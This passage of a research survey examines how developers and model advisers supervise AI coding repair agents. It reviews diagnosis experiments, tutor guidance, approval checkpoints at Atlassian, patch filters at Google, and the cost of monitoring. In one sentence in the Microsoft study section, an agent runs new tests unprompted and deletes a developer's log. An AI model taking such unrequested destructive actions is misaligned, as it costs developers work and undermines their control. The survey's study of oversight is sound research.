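- **Root cause:** In Python 3, this conversion produces a printed representation of the bytes instead of decoding them.
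- **Solution idea:** Use a function that decodes the bytes, such as `to_native_string`.
- **Dependencies:** The problem is confined to this conversion.
- **Testing impact:** Add tests that supply the method name as bytes.

The researchers gave the diagnoses to five repair models, each in two agent frameworks, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the resolve rates with the SWE-agent framework. As a control, some agents received a diagnosis of a different, randomly chosen bug. Others received a diagnosis that GPT-5.2 had written after seeing the developers' fix.

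| Agent's model | No diagnosis | Diagnosis of another bug | Diagnosis of this bug | Diagnosis based on the real fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.8% | 33.8% | 49.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.7% | 40.2% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 43.2% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.0% | 58.6% | 63.0% | 86.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 89.2% |

The weaker agents gained 8 to 11 percentage points, while the strongest lost 4. Across all ten combinations of model and framework, the average gain was 4.4 points. The paper's headline figure of 5.95 points is higher because it uses the better of two results for each combination. One of those results excludes diagnoses that a judge model rated poorly after seeing the developers' fix, which a live supervisor would not have.

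Even a diagnosis based on the real fix left between 11% and 35% of tasks unsolved. Good advice does not guarantee a correct patch, because the agent still has to write and check it.

Diagnoses can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, even when the average barely changes. With Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands framework, the diagnoses raised the overall resolve rate only from 61.6% to 62.6%. But the rate rose from 74.8% to 80.4% on tasks where the judge rated the diagnosis at least 4 out of 5, and fell from 38.5% to 31.3% on the rest. The agent already did much worse on those remaining tasks without advice, so the diagnoses were less reliable where it needed more help.

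The quality of the adviser also matters. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, ranked a correct file first on 79% of tasks, compared with 88% for the larger model. Its diagnoses lowered Qwen3-Coder-30B's resolve rate by 0.9 and 7.2 points in the two frameworks, but still raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's by 4.0 and 0.8 points.

Diagnoses can reduce token use even when they don't produce more correct patches. On average, agents with a diagnosis from the larger model used 23.1% fewer tokens. With Qwen3-Coder-480B in SWE-agent, the tokens used before the first edit fell by 66% while the resolve rate stayed at 63.0%.

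### Where, why or what to change

To find out which notes mattered, Tamoyan and colleagues removed some of them and repeated the SWE-agent runs with two of the models. Every version kept the file and line numbers.

| Notes supplied with the locations | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Change | MiniMax-M2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis or locations | 44.7% | | 74.4% | |
| Solution idea | 51.2% | +6.5 | 72.2% | −2.2 |
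| Location explanation and root cause | 50.8% | +6.1 | 72.0% | −2.4 |
| All three of these notes | 52.0% | +7.3 | 68.8% | −5.6 |
| All five notes | 54.0% | +9.3 | 70.4% | −4.0 |

The researchers conclude that the solution idea contains slightly more useful information than the other notes. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between 6.5 and 6.1 points is two tasks out of 500, and chance alone typically changes a score on this benchmark by more than that. The gap of about 3 points between the solution idea and the full diagnosis could also be partly due to chance.

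No version supplied the locations without notes, so some or all of the 6-point gain could come from the file and line numbers. The experiment shows that a diagnosis can help a weaker agent, but not which part of the diagnosis helps.

With MiniMax-M2.5, which already solved three quarters of its tasks alone, every version lowered the resolve rate.

### How much code the agent needs to see

Knowing which line to change may not be enough to fix a bug. In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 848 issues that strong models had solved at least twice and identified the code that the successful runs had read in common. They had a model add further passages, then checked the result by hand. This code came from an average of 4.3 files per issue, while the developers' fixes changed an average of 1.4. A supervisor who names only the file to edit therefore leaves the agent to find most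 of the code it needs to understand.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 only selected passages and asked it to repair the bug. It resolved 59.7% of the tasks when given the key code and 4.7% when given random passages. When general coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code chose the passages, it resolved between 41.3% and 50.3%.

In a further test, the researchers varied how much of the key code was visible, from none to all in steps of 25%. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, repairs on the easier tasks mostly failed when less than half the code was visible, and the success rate jumped when visibility rose from 50% to 75%. Extra code made much less difference on harder tasks, probably because the model couldn't make the repair even with the right information.

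These percentages count separate regions of code, not lines, so a selection can include part of most regions while leaving out most of their lines. The general coding agents' selections covered only 14% to 19% of the key lines, yet GPT-5.4 often produced a correct repair from those selections.

Unlike GPT-5.4 in this test, a live agent can also search for whatever the supervisor leaves out. The threshold therefore indicates how much an agent has to read before it edits, rather than how much a supervisor has to supply. If the agent is about to edit after reading only the function named in the error message, a list of related places to read could be more useful than another hint about that function.

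Adding irrelevant code did little harm, whereas Tamoyan and colleagues found that a diagnosis of the wrong bug lowered the resolve rate in nine of ten combinations. The experiments differ in many ways, but a plausible reason is that a wrong diagnosis can steer the agent toward the wrong cause, while irrelevant code only gives it more to read. A supervisor who is unsure of the cause may do better to name several places to inspect than to commit to one explanation.

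### Guidance written by human tutors

*CREF* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, used guidance written by people. Its TutorCode benchmark was built from 1,239 faulty C++ programs that 427 students wrote at a programming school. The school's tutors spent an average of 26.7 minutes resolving each student's problem.

The researchers first gave language models only the faulty program and the problem it was meant to solve. They then tested three kinds of extra information:

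- **Tutor guidance:** a tutor's specific advice about the faulty program.
- **Solution description:** a general explanation of how to solve the programming problem.
- **Failing tests:** cases in which the program gave the wrong output.

Tutor guidance helped the models most, and adding the other two kinds of information improved the results further. This supports specific guidance over general guidance, because the tutor's advice concerns the mistake in one student's program, whereas the solution description applies to every student who attempts the problem.

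CREF, the system the researchers built from these findings, gives the model all three kinds of information in a conversation that also includes the model's earlier failed attempts. It raised the average success rate over five attempts by between 17.2% and 24.6% compared with giving the model only the program and problem. With GPT-4, the rate reached 76.6%. These gains come from the whole system, so the tutors' guidance accounts for only part of them.

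Having a person explain the mistake and a model write the repair is a promising way to divide the work. When the company used CREF in its teaching, with tutors giving the initial feedback, debugging time fell by 71.2% and costs by 69.9%.

The results may not apply to a developer supervising an agent. The students' programs were attempts at set problems with known solutions, so a tutor could compare a faulty program with a correct one. A developer supervising the repair of a new bug usually has no correct version to compare against. The models were also much weaker than current ones and could not run the program. An agent can now find many failing cases without help, so supplying them probably helps less than it did in 2024.

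### One sentence about a database client

In some runs, the agent needs only one fact. One example is django-11239, the PostgreSQL task mentioned earlier, which Liu and colleagues repeated with an adviser, the Expert, in their Expert-Executor experiment. The task concerned Django's `dbshell` command, which opens the database's own command-line client (`psql` for PostgreSQL). The requested change was to pass `psql` the user's SSL settings, which control the encrypted connection to the database.

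1. The agent found the right code and understood the goal.
2. It planned to pass the settings to `psql` as command-line arguments, such as `--set=sslmode=...`.
3. Its instructions required it to show the plan to the Expert before editing.
4. The Expert replied that `psql` reads these settings from environment variables, such as `PGSSLMODE`. Environment variables are named values that a program receives from the system when it starts.
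5. The agent changed its plan and wrote the correct fix.

The Expert named the mechanism and a variable, which told the agent what was wrong with its plan and what to write instead. A more general hint, such as "Check how `psql` handles security settings", would also have been correct, but the agent thought it already knew how.

The agent could also easily check the advice by looking up `PGSSLMODE` in the PostgreSQL documentation, or by setting the variable and inspecting the connection. Such advice is safer than a general opinion about the design because the agent can find out with little effort if the supervisor is wrong.

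Finally, the advice came before the edit, so the agent had no code to undo and no test built around the wrong method. Running the code might not have exposed the mistake, because the `--set` option in `psql` defines a variable for use in scripts. The client would have accepted the argument without applying the security setting.

The Expert ran on the same model as the repair agent, so the model evidently had the fact but did not use it when planning the fix. A second look at the plan was enough to retrieve it, so an agent that misses a fact about a public tool does not always need help from a person or a stronger model. It does need a person's help when only a developer knows the fact.

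This single run cannot show how much each of these qualities contributed. Correcting a fact does not always fix a patch, as the earlier experiment on false claims showed.

### Wrong guidance in the bug report

People who report bugs often suggest a solution, so an agent often has guidance before any supervisor steps in. In scikit-learn-25102, the reporter wanted scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, to preserve the data types of a table's columns. They proposed adding a `dtypes` argument to the function that builds the output table, and the agent followed this suggestion.

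The types had already disappeared by then because the library had earlier converted the input table to a NumPy array, which normally has a single data type for all its values. The real fix was in the two files that perform this conversion. Liu and colleagues classify this as a failure to diagnose the problem independently. A supervisor could have helped by asking the agent to find where the types first changed.

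A suggested solution can also be partly right. In sympy-15599, the reporter proposed a change to the way SymPy simplifies remainders. The change corrected the reported example, the remainder when 3*i* is divided by 2, and would have passed a test based only on that example, but it gave wrong answers in other cases.

Even an accurate example in a bug report can lead an agent to the wrong code. The report for django-14034 showed a form field called `MultiValueField` failing to enforce its required parts. The agent changed that field's validation code, but the developers' fix was in another file, `boundfield.py`. When Tamoyan and colleagues ran their diagnostic model on the same task, it also placed the fault in the validation code.

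A second model that starts from the same report can repeat the agent's mistake, and its agreement may make the wrong theory look better supported. A supervisor checks the theory more independently by tracing the faulty value through the code or asking the user what should happen.

### Edits that conflict with the task

A supervisor can also guide an agent by changing the code directly. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the SWE-chat collection of real coding sessions and found code changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of them.

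The researchers then tested how agents respond when a user's edit is wrong. They had a model write small, plausible edits, averaging seven lines, that conflicted with the task. They used tests to confirm that the developers' fix would fail if the edit stayed in place, so the agent had to notice the edit and correct or remove it.

During each run, the software made the edit when the agent reached the relevant code, and a simulated user sent a message about it. The software could do this up to three times, so the edit might return after the agent removed it. The main experiment covered 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and nine models, with three runs in each condition.

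Tan and colleagues designed edits that conflicted with the task, and these lowered the resolve rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The drop was 1.3 points for GPT-5.5, 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Because the conflict was deliberate, these figures do not estimate the harm from developers' ordinary edits.

Of the runs that turned from success to failure, 63.3% still contained the conflicting behaviour at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced the user's code with something else that was wrong. Models that challenged the edits more often tended to lose less performance, although this comparison covers only nine models.

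Further tests separated the effect of the code from that of the message:

| What the agent received | Models tested | Change in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| A message without an edit | 4 | −2.0 to +3.0 points |
| A conflicting edit without a message | 4 | −9.5 to −1.0 points |
| A conflicting edit with a message | 4 | −12.0 to −1.5 points |
| A small edit that fitted the task but did not complete it | 7 | −0.1 points on average |

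The conflicting code appears to have caused most of the drop in performance. Telling the agent about the edit did not reliably prevent the drop, since three of the four models did slightly worse when told. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

In the last row, edits that fitted the task neither helped nor harmed the agents on average, so writing part of the fix may be a poor use of a developer's time. If the developer has to edit the code during a run, it is probably safer to state what the edit should do and have the agent test it. The number of tests alone was not a useful guide, because among agents that opposed the user's edit, successful and failed runs both had a median of one test afterwards.

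### Standing advice in instruction files

Some developers write advice once and store it in a file that the agent reads at the start of every task. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) argues that agents need operational knowledge that the code does not contain, such as how to run the test suite, which files hold which parts of the system, and which ways of working have led to wrong fixes.

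A working test command is a good candidate for such a file because it is specific, easy to check, and relevant to nearly every task. It could also prevent some of the setup problems that use up an agent's steps before it begins a repair.

Most of the advice in a longer file will not concern the current bug, and irrelevant advice may hurt the repair. In the SHERLOC experiment, diagnoses of unrelated bugs lowered MiniMax-M2.5's resolve rate by 13.4 points in one framework and 8.2 in the other. Those diagnoses were presented as explanations of the current bug, which the advice in an instruction file normally is not, so irrelevant advice in a file would probably do less harm. But a note such as "date errors usually come from the time-zone code" could mislead an agent in the same way when the cause lies elsewhere. The agent also has to reread the file at every step, and the advice can become outdated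 as the code changes.

### Guidance ranked by strength of evidence

The table ranks the kinds of guidance by the strength of the evidence that they lead to more correct patches. Results from many tasks, compared with runs without the guidance, count for more than individual cases. The ranking does not show how much each kind would help in a particular run. If the agent lacks only one fact, supplying it may help more than a long diagnosis.

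Task reminders appear under advice about how the agent should work, because the experiments did not test them separately. A bare request to reconsider comes last. The closest test of such a request in program repair is in *Steer, Don't Solve*, where untrained critics gave generic advice and one of them lowered an agent's resolve rate.

| Guidance | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A missing requirement | Answers to questions helped all six models in *Ambig-SWE* | Researchers had removed the information, and a model played the user |
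| 2. Advice about the agent's way of working, without code or specific technical suggestions | Gains of about 18 points for two agents in *Steer, Don't Solve* | Both agents were weak, and the adviser was a much stronger model |
| 3. A full diagnosis with locations | An average gain of 4.4 points across ten combinations of model and framework | It lowered the strongest agent's resolve rate |
| 4. A person's specific advice about the mistake | The most useful of three kinds of information on TutorCode | Short programs with known solutions, and older models |
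| 5. The cause or the proposed change, without the rest of the diagnosis | Gains of 6.1 and 6.5 points for one agent | Both came with locations, and both lowered another agent's resolve rate |
| 6. The relevant code or its location | 59.7% of tasks resolved with the key code visible, against 4.7% with random code | The agent could not search for more code |
| 7. A single technical fact | The `psql` run | One case, with no comparison run |
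| 8. Standing instructions | A plausible argument that agents need knowledge missing from the code | Irrelevant advice can mislead the agent |
| 9. Part of the fix, written into the code | No average gain across seven models | The edits were small, and a model wrote them |
| 10. A bare request to reconsider | No measured gain | The nearest test used generic advice, not a bare request |

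## How developers supervise repair agents and what it costs

Most of the supervisors described so far were models. Developers who supervise an agent set its direction, track its progress and evaluate its output, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). The studies below suggest that developers concentrate on the direction and the output, and seldom interrupt a run.

### Nineteen developers and 33 open issues

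In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers working on 33 open issues in open-source projects they had already contributed to. The developers used the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only three had used Cursor before. The researchers asked them to rely on the agent where possible and to make only small changes by hand.

The developers abandoned four issues for outside reasons, such as doubts about whether the reported problem was real. They resolved 16 of the other 29, or 55%. An issue counted as resolved if the developer was satisfied enough with the patch to submit it, although six of the 16 patches still needed configuration or tests that did not fit into the session. Developers resolved all five bugs that affected only the user interface, where they could see the result on the screen, but only 5 of the 13 other bugs.

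Some developers gave the agent the whole issue at once, which Kumar and colleagues call the one-shot strategy. Others divided the issue into smaller tasks and checked each result before requesting the next.

| What the developer did | Issues resolved when they did | Issues resolved when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Divided the issue into smaller tasks | 83% | 38% (one-shot) |
| Gave the agent expert knowledge | 14 of 22 (64%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
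| Wrote or edited some code by hand | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 10 of 19 (53%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Expert knowledge here means facts about the code or the project's conventions that are not available in the issue or the agent's environment. For example, one developer told the agent that the project does not usually set an upper limit on a version number.

The numbers are small, and the developers chose how to work, so the table cannot show that closer involvement caused the successes. A developer who understands a bug well enough to divide it into parts may be more likely to fix it by any method. The table may also understate any benefit of closer involvement, because developers may have used the one-shot strategy on easier issues. One experienced Cursor user reserved it for well-contained issues.

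Developers often supplied expert knowledge only after seeing the agent's first attempt. Such knowledge appeared in 49% of prompts that asked for a new change and 65% of prompts that asked the agent to refine an earlier one. A developer can hardly list in advance every unwritten fact that an agent might lack, but a wrong patch shows which fact is missing.

### Watching without stepping in

The developers usually let the agent finish and then asked for a correction. Such requests made up 52% of the prompts that sought code changes. The developers followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts but stopped it early in only 11%. They rejected its code changes 10% of the time and returned to an earlier point in the conversation on 15% of issues.

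One developer noticed that the agent's test command was taking a long time and knew from experience with the project that this meant the tests were failing. The developer neither stopped the agent nor told it, and worked on the issue by hand until the agent found the failures itself. This probably wasted only a little time, but in a longer run the agent might have built several more steps on code the developer already knew was broken.

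Another developer could see that the agent was no longer doing anything useful, but waited for the agent to finish for fear that something would break. This caution had some basis. When one developer wrote code alongside the agent, the agent duplicated part of the fix. While another was reading a test log, the agent ran new tests without being told to and deleted the log.

Developers were more likely to stop an agent that took many actions, such as edits or commands, in one response. They stopped it in 39% of responses with more than three actions and in 9% of those with three or fewer.

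### Supervision in everyday work

The developers in this study knew researchers were observing them, and most were new to the tool, so they may have watched more closely than usual. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day, and found that they rarely monitored a run as it happened. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning. They set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent, gave it small tasks and reviewed the result. The researchers suspect the small tasks made live monitoring less necessary, because the agent finished quickly and its work was easy to check.

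A few developers treated an unusually long run or conversation as a warning that the agent was losing track. Length takes almost no effort to notice, but in the earlier comparisons of runs on the same task, it was weak evidence of failure.

Two developers said that correcting an agent mid-run was inefficient and unreliable. One found that the agent did not get back on track even when given the right context, so this developer stopped it, added the context to the prompt and started again. The experiments on restarts suggest that it is better to save the agent's edits before restarting.

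Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. Some assumed the agent had done what its plan said, and some assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests. A reviewer who took either shortcut would miss the calendar error, because that agent followed its plan and every test passed.

Interviews cannot show how often developers step in, but session logs can. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories by September 2026. A turn in these sessions starts with the user's prompt and ends with the agent's response. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

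- Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns.
- Users pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that the result did not work.
- The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

These figures come from the September version of the collection, which has more than three times as many sessions as the first release in April. They differ slightly from the ones King and Flanigan cited. The pushback rate is approximate because the labels came from a small language model that agreed with human labels 79% of the time in a test. The users were early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

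Users thus corrected the agent between turns about ten times as often as they interrupted it, perhaps partly because most turns are too short to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, nine in ten ended within a minute and a half, and only about one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. The 4.5% figure covers turns of all lengths, so it is weak evidence of how often developers interrupt an hour-long repair.

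Interruptions were especially common just after the agent finished a plan. Leaving planning mode was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, but made up only 0.1% of all its actions. This is a convenient time to step in because the plan is short and the agent has not yet changed any code. Some of these interruptions may be users declining a plan when prompted to approve it.

Experience also changes how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports measurements that Anthropic published in February 2026. New Claude Code users let the agent act without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This is consistent with their approving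 fewer actions, because users who have switched approvals off can't decline a bad action in advance and must interrupt the agent to stop it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, so their higher interruption rate does not prove that they are better at noticing mistakes.

### Fixed points for approval

A team can avoid live monitoring by making the agent wait for approval at set points. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a system at the software company Atlassian that works this way.

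1. An engineer chooses an issue and the repository that contains the code.
2. A model lists the files that it expects to change, and the engineer corrects or confirms the list.
3. The model writes a plan for each file. The engineer can edit the plan, ask for another or approve it.
4. A second model writes the code and revises it in response to errors from compilers and other checking tools. The engineer reviews the code and can ask for changes.
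5. The engineer opens a pull request, which asks other engineers to review the change and merge it into the project.

Atlassian introduced HULA to its engineers between July and September 2024, using GPT-4. The table follows the 663 issues on which they tried it.

| Stage reached | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer started HULA | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
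| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Engineers merged the pull request | 56 | 59% |

Only 8% of the issues ended with merged code. The largest loss was the 281 issues that engineers dropped after approving the plan and seeing the code, so approving a plan was a poor sign that they would want the code.

Engineers approved 82% of plans, but in a survey of 109 users, only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue. The two figures are not directly comparable, because engineers could edit a plan before approving it and the survey covered only people who had reached the coding stage. Engineers may also have approved some plans just to see what the model would write, and an approval step does little good if approving a plan is easier than reading it.

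The fixed order of stages also made it hard for 14 respondents to return to an earlier stage or change its results. An engineer who learned something from the generated code could not easily update the plan. Another 14 complained about the effort of writing a detailed enough issue. Atlassian's issues had a median length of 75 tokens, compared with 295 in SWE-bench Verified, because its teams often explain work in meetings and chats.

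Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not test HULA without the approval points, so nobody knows how many of the 56 merged changes depended on them. Current models would produce better code than GPT-4 did. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported a total of about 900 merged pull requests.

In the calendar example, the plan might have read, "If the day does not exist, use the last day of the month." An engineer could easily approve that. The approval point would help only if the engineer asked what happens in March, or if the plan had to include a few example dates.

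### Where the time goes

An intervention takes longer than typing a message, because the developer also has to notice the problem, understand it and check the result. Few studies have timed these steps separately.

| Cost | What takes the time | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Following the run as it happens | Turns in SWE-chat had a median length of about 20 seconds, but a few lasted nearly an hour |
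| Switching attention | Leaving other work and getting back into it | None in these studies |
| Understanding the run | Working out what the agent did and why | None separate from review |
| Writing advice | Finding the missing fact and putting it into words | 11.0 prompts per issue for developers who divided the work, 7.0 for the others |
| Delay | The agent waiting for the developer, or the developer for the agent | None in these studies |
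| False alarms | Examining runs that needed no help | 133 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions were neutral or harmful |
| Reviewing patches | Reading, testing and correcting the result | 7.3 minutes to judge a correct patch and 10.3 for a wrong one, in the 2022 experiment by Zhang and colleagues |

The Microsoft study allows a rough estimate of how long supervision takes. The 19 developers wrote 269 prompts in sessions scheduled for an hour each, or about four minutes per prompt. That includes writing the prompt, watching the agent and reviewing its work, as well as a short tutorial at the start. Supervising an agent during a normal day probably takes longer, because these developers had no other work to leave and return to.

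Watching agents work can take a lot of time because people use them so much. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A developer who watched all of that work live would have much less time for other work.

Delay is harder to notice. A developer who waits for the agent loses time, but the Microsoft developers who tried to work in parallel risked conflicting edits. When the agent waits for an answer or an approval, the run can stall for hours, which may not matter overnight but does when a customer is waiting for the fix.

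Understanding the code takes longer when an agent wrote it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who spent "quite a bit of time" finding out how the code worked in order to change something as small as a font size. When an agent makes a correction, it may also change parts of the code that the developer didn't mention, so developers felt they had to review the whole change again after every round.

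Developers still need to review an agent's work even when most of it is good. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but 45.1% of the merged requests needed further changes first, so only about 46% of all the requests were merged unchanged. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026), a study of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, found that those drawn into code review needed significantly more human attention.

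Leaving all the coding to the agent does not clearly save time or money. Baumann and colleagues compared how much of each sessions used per 100 lines of code that reached the project.

| Who wrote the code | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote more than 99% | $2.71 | 10.7 minutes |
| The developer and the agent shared the work | $0.92 | 5.5 minutes |
| The developer wrote all of it | $1.33 | 7.6 minutes |

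The comparison favours shared work, which appears to take the fewest tokens and the least time. The totals include lines the developer wrote, which use no tokens, and the recorded time leaves out any coding the developer did before or after the session. The tasks also differed. The table is stronger evidence that full delegation still takes time than it is that shared work saves time.

### Showing developers fewer bad patches

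If reviewing patches is one of the main demands on developers' time, a team can reduce it by not showing them patches that are probably wrong. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested two filters for this at Google. One screens out bugs the repair agent is unlikely to fix, and the other rejects patches that are unlikely to be correct.

**Declining bugs.** Before the agent starts, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the bug's title and description, but not the code, and answers "success" or "failure". The system declines the bug if the model gives "success" a probability below 50%. The prompt contains five criteria that the researchers derived from 50 other bugs: the report should describe a clear problem, point to the code, suggest a small fix, explain how to reproduce the bug and contain all the necessary information.

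**Rejecting patches.** After the agent finishes, each patch goes through several checks.

1. The system builds the code and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. If the bug came with a test that reproduces it, the system runs that test instead.
2. It rejects the patch if the last test that the agent ran had failed.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the original versions of the changed files, then writes a specification of what a correct fix should do. It does not see the patch at this point.
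4. In a separate call, the model compares the patch and the agent's test results with the specification. It answers yes or no, explains its answer, and the system calculates a confidence score from the probabilities of the words in a positive answer.

Developers can then see every patch that received a yes, or only those with the highest scores.

The main test used 174 bugs that people at Google had reported. The agent, which also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each bug 20 times with a limit of 25 steps. A patch counted as successful if it passed a test that neither the agent nor the filters had access to. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that a developer reviews one patch for each remaining bug.

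| Filters | Bugs left | Chance that a shown patch succeeds | Successful patches expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Decline unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Also reject patches that receive a no | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Also reject all but the top quarter of scores | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Also reject all but the top tenth of scores | 12 | 53% | 6 |

With the strictest filters, a developer would find a successful patch in about one of every two reviews, compared with one in nine without them. The filters worked better together than separately, and with the strictest patch filter alone, only 29% of reviews would find a successful patch. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to approve a patch when it sees a plausible one, while a model that sees only the report judges the report's quality.

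The filtering behind this improvement also loses many good fixes. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, but the published percentages imply that the bug filter rejected about 30 of those 47. The patch filter accepted 54% of the patches that passed the hidden test when it gave a simple yes or no, 36% at the top-quarter setting and 16% at the top-tenth setting.

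Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how long reviews take. Reviewing everything would yield about 13 more successful patches than the strictest setting but could require 162 more reviews, or roughly 12 for each additional fix. At ten minutes per review, which is close to the times in the 2022 experiment, each additional fix would take two hours of review. A team might accept that for serious bugs but not for minor ones.

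The filters also let some wrong patches through. One report asked for numbers to appear without decimals in a particular case, but the agent changed a setting that removed decimals everywhere. The filter accepted the patch because the model's specification named the right function but did not limit the change to that case. As with the calendar error, the patch matched an incorrect expectation. In earlier experiments, people also accepted many wrong patches, so developers should still check patches with high scores.

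Cambronero and colleagues also tested the patch filter on two groups of bugs reported by software. The first group contained 198 null pointer exceptions from a live deployment. These crashes occur when a program tries to use an object that does not exist. Code owners or the researchers judged the patches. The strictest setting raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%, while a plain yes-or-no filter made little difference.

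The second group had 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as misuse of memory. Each bug came with a test that reproduced it, and half of the patches that passed this test were correct. The filter's strictest setting raised that to 62%. But a developer who instead looked at four passing patches per bug would find a correct one for 74% of the bugs, a better result than any of the filters achieved. The filter brought no meaningful improvement for the two most common types of bug, data races and uninitialised values. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same data at once without coordination. A patch can stop one by adding a lock, but a developer may still reject the patch if the lock holds up too much other work.

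All the models in these tests are now old, and better ones would change the numbers. Even with better models, the bug filter may still tend to accept the same kinds of reports. The reports it accepted were longer on average than those it declined (1,239 characters against 772) and mentioned more names from the code. If the filter declines a bug, the developer might get further by adding the missing details than by giving up on the agent.

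### When an intervention is worth its cost

Stepping in is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the full cost of doing so:

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

Here p₀ is the run's chance of success if left alone, p₁ is its chance after the intervention, and V is the value of a correct fix. C covers the whole intervention, including the time to understand the run, the delay and any extra tokens. V and C are convenient to measure in minutes of developer time.

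If a fix is worth 60 minutes and advising takes 5, the supervisor should advise the agent only in the second of the two invented runs from the beginning. Advice raises the first run's chance of success from 30% to 35%, a gain worth 3 minutes, which is less than the time spent advising. It raises the second run's chance from 60% to 90%, a gain worth 18 minutes.

HiSentinel's 242 interventions led to seven more fixes overall. If each intervention took two minutes, as assumed earlier, a person would have needed 484 minutes to handle them all, or about 69 minutes per extra fix. The work would be justified only if each extra fix were worth more than that much of the person's time.

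To keep the person's time to at most 15 minutes per fix, the alarms would have to be more selective than HiSentinel's interventions. Seven fixes would allow 105 minutes in total, enough for 52 alarms, or about one per task. HiSentinel intervened about five times per task. A knowledgeable developer's guidance might also help more per alarm than HiSentinel's messages did, but nobody has measured this.

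The Microsoft study gives a rough example with human developers. Those who divided the work used four more prompts per issue than the others, or about 16 more minutes at four minutes per prompt, and their success rate was 45 percentage points higher. If dividing the work caused the entire difference, it would be worthwhile for any fix worth more than about 36 minutes of a developer's time, but that threshold would rise to about 107 minutes if it caused only a third.

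The rule applies once a developer has noticed a problem. Watching takes time even in runs that need no help, and the useful interventions have to make up for that time too. Suppose a developer watches ten runs of ten minutes each and finds one that needs advice. That intervention would have to save more than 100 minutes beyond the time it takes to make. If the agent works in 20-second turns, watching ten of them takes a little over three minutes. This may be why developers readily watch short turns but prefer to leave long runs alone and check them at a plan, a test result or the final patch.

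A developer should also count the damage that an intervention prevents, which can far exceed the value of the fix. If deleted files would take 40 hours to recreate, two-minute checks save time overall when they prevent more than one such loss per 1,200 checks. Requiring approval for destructive commands can therefore make sense even if the developer almost always approves them.

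## How intervention policies are tested

Suppose a supervisor tells the calendar agent at step 4 to count from the original start date, and the agent then submits a correct patch. The advice may have saved the run, or the agent might have noticed the mistake on its own. Nobody can know which, because the run without advice never took place. The outcome of that run is called a counterfactual, and every test of an intervention policy needs a substitute for it.

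Ordinary logs are a poor way to measure whether intervention helps, because people tend to step in when the work is going badly. Suppose developers leave an agent alone on 100 easy tasks, and it solves 80. They then advise it on 100 hard tasks, and it solves 40, when it would have solved only 20 alone. The advice doubled the success rate on the hard tasks, yet the log shows 40% success with advice and 80% without.

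Researchers have five better methods.

| Method | Substitute for the missing run | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | An annotator's opinion that the agent needed help | If help at that step would have changed the result |
| Replay of recorded runs | Another recorded attempt at the same task | The effect of advice, which the recorded agents never received |
| Paired runs | A separate run of the task without the supervisor | How much of the difference is due to chance |
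| Branching from a saved state | A second continuation from the same step | The effect of anything the saved copy leaves out |
| Randomised test in production | Sessions that did not get the supervisor, chosen at random | Which of the interventions helped |

Replay suited the restart experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues because a restart is another attempt at the task, but replay cannot test the effect of advice.

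### Three annotators and one run

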